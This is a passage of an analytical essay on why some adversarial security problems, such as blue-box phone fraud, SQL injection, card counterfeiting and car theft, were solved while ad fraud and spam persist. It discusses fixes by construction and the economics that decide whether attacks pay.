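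Prosecutors had some success as well. In November 2018 the American authorities charged eight men over two schemes, Methbot and 3ve. Methbot's operators rented servers in data centres, programmed them to imitate people watching ads, and pretended that the ads were on thousands of well-known sites. 3ve's operators used about 1.7 million infected computers. A jury convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. DoubleVerify (2025), a verification company that supplied evidence against him, calls this one of the only convictions of a digital ad fraudster.

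Prosecutors said that advertisers had paid more than $7 million because of Methbot and more than $29 million because of 3ve. The combined sum is about half of one per cent of what White Ops expected advertisers to lose to fraud in 2017 alone. White Ops had earlier estimated that Methbot was making $3 million to $5 million a day. Prosecutors may charge only what they can prove, but the gap is still large.

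### Six billion dollars or a hundred billion

Other forecasters expected losses to rise sharply. In 2022, three years after calling the war on ad fraud winnable, the ANA quoted a forecast by the research firm Juniper that losses were likely to reach $100 billion a year by 2023. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* cites that forecast and one from the World Federation of Advertisers.

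| Forecaster | Year | Annual loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANA and White Ops | 2017 | $6.5 billion | Bot traffic that advertisers pay for |
| ANA and White Ops | 2019 | $5.8 billion | Bot traffic that advertisers pay for |
| Juniper | 2023 | $100 billion | Several kinds of advertising fraud |
| World Federation of Advertisers | 2025 | Over $50 billion | Advertising fraud "on current trends" |

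The forecasters were partly counting different things. Suppose a gang creates fake impressions that would cost advertisers $1 million. Filters reject $600,000 worth before anyone pays, and advertisers get another $200,000 back. The gang attempted $1 million of fraud, but advertisers lost $200,000. Tiffany said that White Ops counted only fraud that beat detection and earned money, because counting every attempt would overstate the loss. Sellers can also cheat advertisers without bots, by charging for ads that never appeared or by showing them to real people on a worse site than the advertiser paid for.

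Even if forecasters agreed on what to count, they would still have to estimate undetected fraud, and no later audit can show whose estimate was best. Juniper's forecast of $100 billion was too high even by its own 2023 estimate of about $84 billion. The ANA's forecast can't be confirmed either. Firms that sell fraud protection have reasons to publish both large figures, to show that customers need it, and falling figures, to show that it works.

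### Ads served to bots

Tuzhilin had suggested that advertisers might hire auditors with no financial conflict of interest. Verification companies such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science later took on much of that work. In March 2025 Adalytics, a smaller company that also analyses advertising, reported that brands paying for these services had been showing ads to bots for years.

Adalytics used records from three bots that visit websites for harmless purposes such as research and security, so it knew no person had seen the ads. The records covered seven years and more than two million sites, and included ads from thousands of advertisers, among them the US Navy and Procter & Gamble. Adalytics also reported that a tool from Integral Ad Science seemed to classify bots as human in 17 per cent of cases when they identified themselves as bots, and in 77 per cent when they didn't.

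The verification companies rejected the findings. Integral Ad Science called them "unsubstantiated and misleading" in *IAS's Multi-Tiered Approach to Combatting Ad Fraud* (2025). DoubleVerify objected that over 90 per cent of the published examples came from a bot that doesn't identify itself by default. The company checked all 115 examples, found no sign of its own measurement in 62 of them, and said it had caught the bot in every case for which it still had full data. Its main objection was that an ad can reach a known bot without costing the advertiser anything, because DoubleVerify removes such impressions from the count after the ad appears. The Media Rating Council, which accredits these companies, made the same point, according to MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report*.

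Both sides could be right about what they observed. Suppose an ad appears ten million times, including 30,000 times to known bots. Someone with the bots' records sees 30,000 wasted ads. If the verification company removes all of them from the bill, the advertiser has lost nothing. Adalytics said invoices it had seen suggested that advertisers did pay. According to AdExchanger's *Adalytics*, it was unclear whether the affected advertisers had. Bots that pose as people are a bigger worry, because DoubleVerify flags those it detects but the customer still has to ask the site for a refund.

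DoubleVerify sued Adalytics, which it describes as a competitor, for false advertising and defamation. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let most of the claims proceed but dismissed one (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). The judge found some of the allegations sufficient at this early stage, though not "overly compelling", and has not decided whose account is correct. Separately, a US senator asked the authorities to investigate whether the verification companies had misrepresented what they could detect, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*.

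### When the customer sends a program

AI has added a kind of visitor that doesn't fit the old definitions well. Some brands that worked with Adalytics reportedly found that their ads had been shown to AI companies' crawlers, programs that collect web pages. Integral Ad Science classes language-model crawlers as legitimate bots, like search engine crawlers. Crawlers will never buy anything, so advertisers should not pay for their visits, even though nobody is committing fraud.

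AI agents that shop for people are harder to classify. The Media Rating Council's 2020 standard lists non-human traffic as a reason to call a visit invalid. Google's definition of invalid clicks refers to genuine interest, but its examples include clicks from automated tools. If someone asks an agent to book a hotel and it clicks on a hotel's ad, the click is automated but the interest is genuine. If the hotel refuses to pay for such clicks, the site that showed the ad earns nothing for helping to make a sale. If the hotel does pay, a fraudster can send thousands of agents with no customer behind them.

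Advertisers can avoid much of this difficulty by paying only for completed sales. Google was reportedly testing such a system in 2006, and some analysts said then that it would be less open to fraud. Tuzhilin thought the evidence for this was weak, and warned that fraudsters could fake lesser actions such as putting a product in a shopping basket. Paying by sale suits a hotel that takes bookings online, but it is much less useful to a soft-drink company, which can't easily tell which of its ads led somebody to buy a can in a shop.

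## Which adversarial problems were solved, and how?

Ads.txt stopped one lie about advertising space, but fraudsters kept telling others. Some older attacks came much closer to disappearing. In the seven cases below, which range from free telephone calls to car theft, somebody changed a system so that an attack stopped working or became too much trouble for most attackers. These are well-known successes, not a random sample, so we can't estimate a base rate from them. But all have dates and most have figures, so we can see how long each fix took to spread and what attackers did afterwards.

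### Telephone calls for nothing

From the 1950s, American telephone exchanges routed long-distance calls by sending tones over the same line that carried the conversation. An exchange could not distinguish another exchange's tones from a caller's. By the early 1960s, people were building "blue boxes" that imitated the tones and let them call anywhere for free. A toy whistle from a cereal packet produced the most useful tone, and an enthusiast named Joe Engressia could whistle it himself.

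AT&T, which ran most of the network, estimated that it lost about $27 million to long-distance fraud of all kinds in 1977, according to Kleinfield's 1978 New York Times article, *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*. That was roughly 0.15 per cent of its long-distance revenue. Many of the tricks needed no electronics. For example, more than a hundred prisoners in one jail made $100,000 worth of calls from its pay phones by giving fake credit card numbers or charging the calls to other people.

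Nobody knew how much of the loss came from blue boxes. Gum and Oxford wrote in *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in AT&T's own magazine, that provable losses from electronic devices were $1 million a year and that the true figure might be many times greater. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum told Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday!* that he later learned of an internal company memo that estimated $50 million a year. The company also tried to find people who used the devices. In 1976 the police arrested 160 people over such devices, and courts convicted 144.

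The lasting fix was to send the exchanges' instructions over a separate data link that customers' lines didn't reach. A caller could still play tones into the telephone, but no equipment responded to them. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) describes the first modern link, which joined exchanges in Madison and Chicago in May 1976.

The idea of separate signalling was much older than the fraud. A companion to Ritchie and Menard's article traces it to a commercial trial in 1922, on lines between New York and Philadelphia that stayed in service through the 1940s. Few other routes were busy enough to justify the expense, and the mechanical equipment cost a lot to maintain. According to *The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990), engineers considered separate signalling again in the 1950s and rejected it as too costly and difficult. AT&T finally built it mainly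 to connect calls faster and to sell services that the tones could not support, with fraud a minor reason. Connecting a call through several exchanges could take 10 to 20 seconds, and the company expected the new system to cut that to about two on many calls.

Several people forecast the end of the blue box, and on the whole their forecasts were good. In *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971), a man who made the devices said the phone company could stop him only by replacing its whole long-distance technology, "which will take them a few billion dollars and twenty years". Kleinfield reported that by 1981 blue-box calls would be almost impossible in much of the country. Ritchie and Menard expected separate signalling on about 80 per cent of the lines between long-distance exchanges by 1985. Gum and Oxford were more cautious and thought electronic fraud would remain something of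 a problem for many years.

They were right about the outcome, but the earlier dates may have been too hopeful. In *What May be the End of Blue Boxing* (1986), an anonymous blue-box user called The Kook conceded that separate signalling would end blue boxing, but wrote that the old tones were still by far the most common signalling method. He had no access to AT&T's records, so this is weak evidence. If he was right, the blue-box seller's date was more accurate than the engineers' dates. Blue boxing still worked on some international routes into the 1990s.

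Blue-box fraud has been eradicated because the exchanges that obeyed a caller's tones are gone, but telephone fraud as a whole is growing. An industry survey quoted in TNS's *The Telecom Fraud Landscape in 2026* put worldwide losses at $41.82 billion in 2025, up from $38.95 billion in 2023. In a 2025 survey published by Delinian, about two thirds of carriers reported a high volume of calls with forged caller numbers. The end of blue-box fraud probably didn't push its users into these other kinds of fraud, because they wanted free calls, which are hardly worth stealing now that calls are so cheap, while today's fraudsters want money.

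### Databases that can't mistake text for a command

A parameterised query, the fix for SQL injection described earlier, works because the database determines what the developer's command does before it receives the visitor's text. If the command is to find a customer by name and a visitor types a piece of SQL instead, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds nobody.

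The blank can only hold a value, such as a name or a date. It can't hold the choice of which column to sort a table by, so a developer who wants to give visitors that choice may be tempted to go back to pasting their text into the command. The safe method is to let visitors choose from a fixed list. Developers also have to convert every query, because an attacker can get in through a single one they missed.

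Database software supported parameterised queries by the early 1990s, before anyone had publicly described SQL injection. Developers were slow to use them, partly because building queries by pasting text together was easy and appeared to work. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when few of the many sites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. He says a decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults and that the attack is now rare in websites, though he gives no counts. With these defaults, many newer programming tools write parameterised queries automatically, so developers are protected without having to think about it.

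Old code keeps the flaw alive. The extortion group CL0P used SQL injection flaws in file-transfer products in two of its big campaigns, in 2021 and 2023. The second, against a product called MOVEit, affected more than 2,000 organisations. So SQL injection is contained across the web as a whole, although it is impossible in any single query that a developer has written properly. (David C doubts that AI models will ever allow an equally complete fix for prompt injection.)

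### Android's change of language

Programs written in C and C++ can read or write outside the piece of memory set aside for them. This usually causes a crash, but an attacker who controls the data may be able to make the program do something its author never wrote. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent this by checking each access as the program runs or by rejecting, before it runs, code that might break the language's memory rules.

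Memory-safety flaws were the largest source of security vulnerabilities in Google's Android phone software from its first release, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*. Google had written parts of Android in Java from the start, but Java doesn't suit the lowest layers of an operating system. Rust can be used for those layers, and Google began accepting it there in 2021.

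Google's reports put memory-safety flaws at 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35 per cent in 2022 and 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025. It was written a couple of months before the year ended, but Vander Stoep expected little change. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, at least at first, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the early drop in share was not simply due to other flaws becoming more common.

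Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Suppose a system contains 100 of these flaws, and people find and fix a fifth of the existing flaws each year. If new code adds 20 a year, the total stays at 100. If developers switch to a safer language for only new code, and that code adds just one flaw a year, the total falls to about 36 after five years.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Its five million lines of Rust had produced one, which Google caught before release, a rate of 0.2 per million. That comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because a single flaw is a tiny sample and people have had much longer to search the older code. Even if researchers eventually found a hundred times as many flaws in the Rust code, its rate would still be 50 times lower. About 4 per cent of the Rust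 code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer can bypass some of the language's checks.

Developers also had reason to switch for their own benefit. Google's engineers spent about 25 per cent less time reviewing changes written in Rust than similar changes in C++, and they withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

Memory-safety flaws in Android are contained and still declining. More than four fifths of Android's known vulnerabilities are now of other kinds, which attackers can use instead. Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist, and much of the world's other software still depends on them, including most of Linux and the large web browsers, where AI models have been finding many flaws this year.

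### Phones and cards that prove who they are

Analogue mobile phones identified themselves by broadcasting their serial numbers and telephone numbers unencrypted. Criminals collected these numbers with radio receivers and copied them into other phones, and the original owners got the bills. The American mobile phone industry's trade association estimated that fraud, most of it cloning, cost carriers about $650 million in 1995.

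Digital phones prove their identity without giving it away:

1. The network sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone combines that number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The network, which has its own copy of the key, does the same calculation and checks that the results match.

Someone listening in hears the random number and the answer. Neither helps with the next call, because the network will send a different number, and the key itself never goes over the air.

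Europe's digital networks had this protection when they opened in 1991. American carriers introduced a similar check in the second half of the 1990s. They also asked customers for PINs and installed equipment that identified each phone by small quirks in its radio signal. By about 2000 cloning had become a minor problem, though the secret key was only one of the reasons. American carriers began closing their analogue networks in 2008, so cloning a phone by listening to its radio signal has now been eradicated.

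Some criminals now persuade a carrier's staff to transfer a victim's number to a new SIM card. This gives them the security codes that banks send by text message, which are worth far more than free calls. British cases rose from 289 to nearly 3,000, according to netnumber's *SIM Swap Fraud Surges 1,055% as Phone Validation Gap Leaves Enterprises Vulnerable* (2025). The company sells phone-number checks and so benefits from the alarm, but the method is real. Better cryptography in the phone doesn't prevent it, because the carrier itself has issued the new card.

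The magnetic stripe on a bank card holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it has a working card. A chip holds a secret key and calculates a new code for each payment, which a copy of the stripe can't do. British banks finished introducing chip and PIN in 2006. Over the following twenty years, losses to counterfeit cards fell by 95 per cent, according to Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone*.

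Losses first rose to a peak of about £170 million in 2008. British cards still carried a magnetic stripe for use abroad, so criminals copied it and used the copies in countries that had not yet adopted chips. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) attributes the later decline to the chip's spread around the world as well as its use in Britain. The remaining losses come from countries without chips.

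| British card fraud | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards: losses | £36.9m | £12.8m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases: losses | £432.3m | £470.2m | £395.7m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchases: cases | 1.44m | 2.16m | 2.22m | 3.20m |

Remote purchase fraud means using stolen card details online, by phone or by post, where the shop can't read the chip. Losses rose from about £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008, while chips were making stolen cards harder to use in British shops. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. By 2016 most of the shift to remote purchase fraud was over. Since then losses have gone up and down without a clear trend, while the number of cases has more than doubled and the average loss has fallen from £300 to £132. In 2025 remote purchases made up about 71 per cent of British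 card fraud losses, and counterfeit cards less than 1 per cent.

Banks tried to protect online payments by sending customers a one-time code. UK Finance says criminals increasingly trick customers into revealing these codes, then use them to make a purchase or add the card to a phone's digital wallet. Foreign payment companies also make the fraud harder to stop. Which? reports that in 2024 overseas firms processed 75 per cent of the card fraud linked to online sales, and that scammers switch between accounts in different markets before any one account is banned.

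Criminals also persuade people to send them money directly, which cost British customers £576.4 million in 2025, nearly as much as all card fraud. A chip doesn't prevent this, because the real customer makes the payment. Counterfeiting is contained at a very low level, but a good part of the fraud moved to other methods.

### A login that fake websites can't reuse

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends someone to an imitation of a website they trust and collects the password they type there. A one-time code offers limited protection, because the victim can type it into the imitation too, and the criminal can pass it to the real site within seconds.

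A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. It answers a challenge much as a digital phone does, but the browser includes the address of the site that sent the challenge. If someone lands on an imitation of their bank's site, the key's answer is for the imitation's address, so the bank will reject it. Because nobody has to notice that the address is wrong, the key succeeds where training people to spot fake pages has largely failed.

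Google began requiring its employees to use security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that it had confirmed no takeovers of work accounts since then, among more than 85,000 staff. Google gave no figure for the period before the keys, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It published better evidence in 2019, from a study of attacks on its customers' accounts. Security keys stopped all the bulk and targeted phishing attacks in the study, while codes sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of the bulk attacks and 76 per cent of the targeted ones.

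Most people still don't have a security key. Since 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft have promoted passkeys, which put the same protection into an ordinary phone or laptop. But most sites that accept a passkey still accept a password as well, so criminals can ask for the password instead. They can also persuade a help desk to reset the account.

Phishing remains very common. American losses to cybercrime rose 26 per cent in 2025 to $20.88 billion, and phishing and related impersonation were the dominant type, according to Biometric Update's *FBI report reveals cybercrime losses hit $20B high with phishing, spoofing dominant*. Attackers are also changing their methods. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* (2025), a security company found fewer attacks using web links than in the previous quarter, while scams by phone call and text message kept rising. Security keys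 can't stop a caller from persuading someone to make a bank transfer.

Google appears to have eliminated password phishing against its own staff. Outside Google, attackers have mostly shifted to people without security keys and to tricks that don't involve a login.

### Cars that won't start without their own key

Thieves once started cars without a key by joining wires behind the ignition. An electronic immobiliser blocks the car's electrical circuits unless the right key is present. Immobilisers went on sale around 1990, at first mainly in expensive models. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring one in every new passenger car from October 1998. The share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998.

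Because the rule applied to new cars regardless of how attractive they were to thieves, economists could measure its effect unusually well. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compares thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers had made the device standard in different models in different years, so the economists could allow for a car's age, model and year of manufacture. Simply comparing new cars with old ones would have been misleading, since a car's age affects its risk of theft.

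Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the immobiliser made a car 72 per cent less likely to be stolen. It also made cars without one about 26 per cent more likely to be stolen, as thieves turned to easier targets, though this estimate is imprecise. They subtracted the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46 per cent.

The net effect also depends on how many cars have the device. Suppose there are 100,000 cars with 500 thefts a year, about the Dutch rate in 1995, and the two percentages stay the same throughout.

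| Cars with an immobiliser | Thefts of cars with one | Thefts of cars without one | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 500 | n/a |
| 50% | 70 | 315 | 385 | −23% |
| 90% | 126 | 63 | 189 | −62% |

Owners of older cars suffer most midway through the change. Displacement then matters less each year as the easily stolen cars are scrapped.

Dutch motorcycle theft was falling too, which suggests that car thieves had not switched to motorcycles. Immobilizers cost about €1,500 for each theft they prevented, which van Ours and Vollaard considered a fraction of the benefit. Australian evidence also supports immobilizers, which the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions rates "Effective" in *Engine Immobilizers (Australia)*. *Will an immobilizer save your car from being stolen?* (Ferapontov, 2020) reports that Dutch vehicle theft fell by 70 per cent altogether between 1995 and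 2008, so other causes probably contributed.

A determined thief could still steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. After about ten years, some thieves also learned to reprogram a car's electronics so it would start without the original key. This took preparation and technical knowledge, which put off casual thieves more than professionals. IEEE Spectrum's *Security Researchers Crack Popular Anti-Theft Protection for Cars* reports that a Dutch and British research team sometimes needed only a few minutes with a laptop to crack the weak cryptographic keys that some manufacturers had chosen.

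Cars that open and start without the driver touching the key gave thieves another opportunity, because they could use equipment to extend the signal from a key inside the owner's house. Police in England and Wales recorded over 500,000 vehicle thefts a year in the early 1990s and only about 75,000 in the early 2010s. The total had climbed to around 130,000 by 2023, partly because of electronic theft, but it was still only about a quarter of what it was before immobilisers.

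The United States never made immobilisers compulsory, and twenty years after their introduction only about a third of American cars had one, compared with almost 90 per cent of Dutch cars. From 2021, online videos spread the news that many Kia and Hyundai models lacked immobilisers, and thefts of those makes rose sharply. Car theft is contained where nearly every car has an immobiliser, although better-equipped thieves have partly reversed the decline.

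### How long the fixes took

| Attack | Fix first available | General use | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone tones | 1922 trial; modern version 1976 | American long-distance network, around 1990 | Eradicated |
| SQL injection | By the early 1990s | Websites, during the 2010s | Contained |
| Memory-safety flaws in Android | First stable version of Rust, 2015 | About half of Google's new low-level Android code, 2024 | Contained |
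| Cloned analogue phones | 1991 | Late 1990s | Eradicated |
| Counterfeit bank cards | Chip cards patented in the 1970s | Britain 2006; United States after 2015 | Contained, with fraud displaced online |
| Password phishing | Open standard for security keys, 2014 | Google's staff 2017; the public not yet | Eradicated at Google, displaced elsewhere |
| Starting cars without a key | About 1990 | New EU cars 1998; most Dutch cars in the 2000s | Contained, with a partial return |

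The length of the wait depends on the starting point chosen. Separate telephone signalling took nearly seventy years from its first trial but about fifteen from the first modern link. Immobilisers took eight years to reach every new car in Europe, then roughly another decade to reach most cars on Dutch roads, because people don't replace their cars when the law changes. Google took three years after the security key standard appeared to move its own staff to the keys, while public adoption still lags after twelve. A forecaster who has seen a fix work should therefore usually allow at least another decade before most people have it, unless one organisation controls all the equipment.

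Apart from the telephone case, dated public forecasts played little part in these successes. Google's Android team did argue in 2024 that using safer languages for new code would bring quick and lasting gains, and the 2025 figure supported this. The prediction was fairly safe because the share had already been falling for several years.

In February 2004, a month after he promised an end to spam, Bill Gates told a security conference in San Francisco that people would rely less and less on passwords. This time he set no deadline. Most people still type passwords 22 years later, but security keys and passkeys suggest that he was right about the trend.

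## What separates the solved problems from the permanent arms races?

AT&T got rid of the blue box, but nobody has got rid of spam. Telephone engineers were probably no better at their jobs than the people who write spam filters, so the explanation is more likely to lie in the problems themselves. Six questions about a problem look useful, and a "yes" to any of them is good news for the defender:

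1. Can designers separate hostile inputs by construction, instead of having to recognise them?
2. Does whoever can fix the problem also bear its cost?
3. Do attackers pay a real price each time they try again?
4. Does one party control the whole system?
5. Can the defence work without blocking more legitimate users than people will put up with?
6. Does general technical progress help defenders more than attackers?

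Several of these come from security economics, which computer scientists and economists have developed since about 2000. Much of that work starts with what the attacker earns and spends.

### When an attack pays

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, wrote down the condition that a criminal who wants money has to meet:

E[G] − C > 0

E[G] is the average gain from an attack, including failed attacks. C is the cost, which includes finding victims and turning a stolen password or a hijacked computer into money.

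If a spammer pays $100 to send a million messages and they bring in ten sales worth $50 each, he makes a profit of $400. If email providers then install a filter that stops 90 per cent of his messages, he makes one sale, loses $50 and has no reason to send more. A filter that stopped only 75 per cent would have left him an average profit of $25, and he would have carried on. Improving a filter may therefore do little to discourage spammers until it passes the break-even point, which in this case is 80 per cent, where he makes just two sales.

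Next he learns a trick that gets half of his original messages through. Each campaign now brings in $250 from five sales, or $150 after the cost of sending, so the trick is profitable if it costs him less than $150 per campaign. Suppose it cost $1,500 to develop and he sends one campaign a day. He makes $3,000 if the providers take 30 days to block the trick, but loses $450 if they take a week. A defender who can't build a better filter may do just as well by updating the existing one faster.

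His sending costs matter too. If he rents hijacked computers and pays $10 per million messages instead of $100, he makes $40 even with the 90 per cent filter in place, and the providers have to stop more than 98 per cent of his mail to make it unprofitable. Separation by construction doesn't have this weakness because it reduces the gain from one kind of attack to nothing, so making attempts cheaper doesn't help the attacker.

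The same condition explains why most possible attacks never happen. Herley pointed out that defending against every attack can't be right for everyone, although security experts have often advised it on the principle that an intruder will use the easiest way in. About two billion people were online when he wrote, and even if two million had been criminals, each would have had a thousand users to attack. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley gave the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

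Criminals do best with attacks such as spam and viruses, which cost hardly any more to aim at two million people than at one million. Herley thought these were a minority of possible attacks, and they are the easiest for defenders to notice. A criminal whose attack takes effort for each victim must first find the right victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and he needs one success in every 20 attempts, he needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Herley had argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that such a criminal needs victims whose wealth is both unusual and easy to see. This fits the gangs that telephone partners at large American law firms.

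This protection depends on attacks being expensive, however, and AI is making them less so. Until recently a criminal could attack many people crudely or a few people carefully. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models will let criminals do both, because a model can study each victim separately without a person's help. Criminals have also mostly ignored obscure software, because a program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier. The paper expected language models to make attacks on such software worthwhile.

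In one test by Carlini and colleagues, a model found about twice as many passwords in half a million emails as a conventional tool did. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool, and they conceded that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. But they noted that a small model could already outperform the original GPT-4 on this kind of task at a hundredth of the price. Someone who was safe in 2011 because finding out their dog's name wasn't worth the effort may therefore not be safe now.

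### The price of another try

Spammers' tricks work for a while and then stop. Dalvi and colleagues studied this by treating spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. In their main experiment, the spammer could add words to a message. He lost one point for each word he added and gained 20 for each spam that got through, so he altered a message only if fewer than 20 extra words would get it past the filter.

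Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter of the type Graham had made popular missed 94 spam messages, and it missed all 481 after the simulated spammer altered them. They then built a filter that worked out which changes would be worthwhile for the spammer and allowed for them. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

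This apparently complete recovery depended on the assumption that each side knew the other's methods and costs. When both sides kept adapting, the filter designed to anticipate the spammer did better than the ordinary one in every round, but its performance swung back and forth between two levels and never settled. Spammers added words that looked innocent, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, and the spammers dropped them. Once spam no longer contained the words, they looked innocent again.

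In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that spammers know a filter's settings, but showed that an attacker can learn enough about some simple filters to get past them. So keeping a filter secret can slow attackers down, but it may not stop them for long.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker risks by failing. The criminals who ran "crypting" services lost nothing when a version of their malware failed a private test, but someone using a counterfeit card has to hand it to a cashier, and a car thief has to stand in the street next to the car. A thief who runs a 1 per cent risk of arrest on each attempt will almost certainly be caught within a thousand attempts, whereas a program that fails 999 times and succeeds once may still make money.

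Easy retries don't always favour the attacker, though. After AT&T moved its signals to a separate link, people could whistle into a telephone as often as they liked without any effect. Easy retries matter mainly when the defence relies on detection.

### Blocking the innocent

Detection would also be difficult even if attackers never adapted, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are. A filter that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will still flag mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough.

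| Harmful requests | Correct flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

In the last row, only 100 of the million requests are harmful. The filter finds 99 of them, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless requests, so about 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. To make half the flags correct, the filter's makers would have to reduce the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

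Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for a medical test and then applied it to software that watches a computer network for intruders. He assumed a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, that share would fall to 58 per cent. But if it caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson had no experiments on computer security staff, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

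Spam filters had an easier job than this, because roughly half of all email is spam. When the filter in the table called an email spam, it would be right 99 per cent of the time. Doubtful mail could also go to a junk folder, where the recipient could still find it. Even so, few people would accept losing one legitimate email in a hundred. Dalvi and colleagues called false positives the "dominant cost" in spam filtering, and their experiments counted one as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a missed spam.

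A fix by construction mostly avoids the need to tell attacks from legitimate input. A filter that looks for SQL in what visitors type may flag the name "O'Brien", because apostrophes also have a meaning in SQL. A parameterised query treats the input as data, so the site doesn't have to decide whether it is an attack.

### Who pays, and who has to agree

A good fix can go unused if the people who could install it don't suffer from the attack. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much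 less fraud, although they spent less on security.

Anderson also described the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer's owner may happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own files, but probably won't spend $1 to stop criminals from using the machine against Amazon or Microsoft. This helps explain why spammers could always find hijacked computers, because the owners hardly noticed and the spam went to other people.

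Buyers may also be unable to tell good security from bad. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore borrowed George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart might offer $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only the bad cars are for sale and the price soon falls to about $1,000. Anderson and Moore thought the software market worked in much the same way. Advertisers who buy fraud protection have a similar difficulty, because they can't count the fraud it misses.

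Telephone companies had a stronger incentive to stop fraud than car makers had to stop theft. AT&T lost revenue to blue boxes, and mobile carriers lost revenue to cloned phones. Car makers lost little when thieves stole a car they had already sold, and might even have sold the owner a replacement. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory, so regulation can sometimes produce a fix when incentives are weak.

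It also matters how many people have to act. Anderson and Moore compared computer security to a medieval city under siege. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's combined effort. Similarly, a program's security may depend on its most careless programmer, while testing depends on the combined effort of the testers. They concluded that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers.

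Control by one party solves this problem. AT&T, for example, could rebuild its exchanges without persuading anyone else. Anderson and Moore described another solution for protective technologies that aren't worth adopting until many others have adopted them. SSH, a secure way of logging in to a distant computer, spread because it benefited a firm even if no other firm used it. Fax machines spread in the same way, since companies first bought them to connect their own offices.

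Fixes that help the first adopter tend to succeed more often than fixes that depend on everyone joining. Payments for email required senders and recipients everywhere to take part, and were never widely adopted. The owner of one website can use parameterised queries, and Google could give its own staff security keys, without waiting for anyone else. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the first person to adopt a fix will benefit right away, as well as whether one party controls the system.

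### Does progress favour the defender?

Anderson thought attackers had an advantage that better testing would not easily remove. He imagined a program with a million flaws, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to come across it. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one flaw. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's flaw. (Anderson's paper has the defender finding 100,000 flaws, but this is ten times too many on his own assumptions. The correct figure makes his point stronger.)

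His defender does badly because 10,000 is such a small share of a million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens as both sides put in more effort. Their simplest model of software flaws is:

S = min(N, A) × [N − min(N, D)] / N

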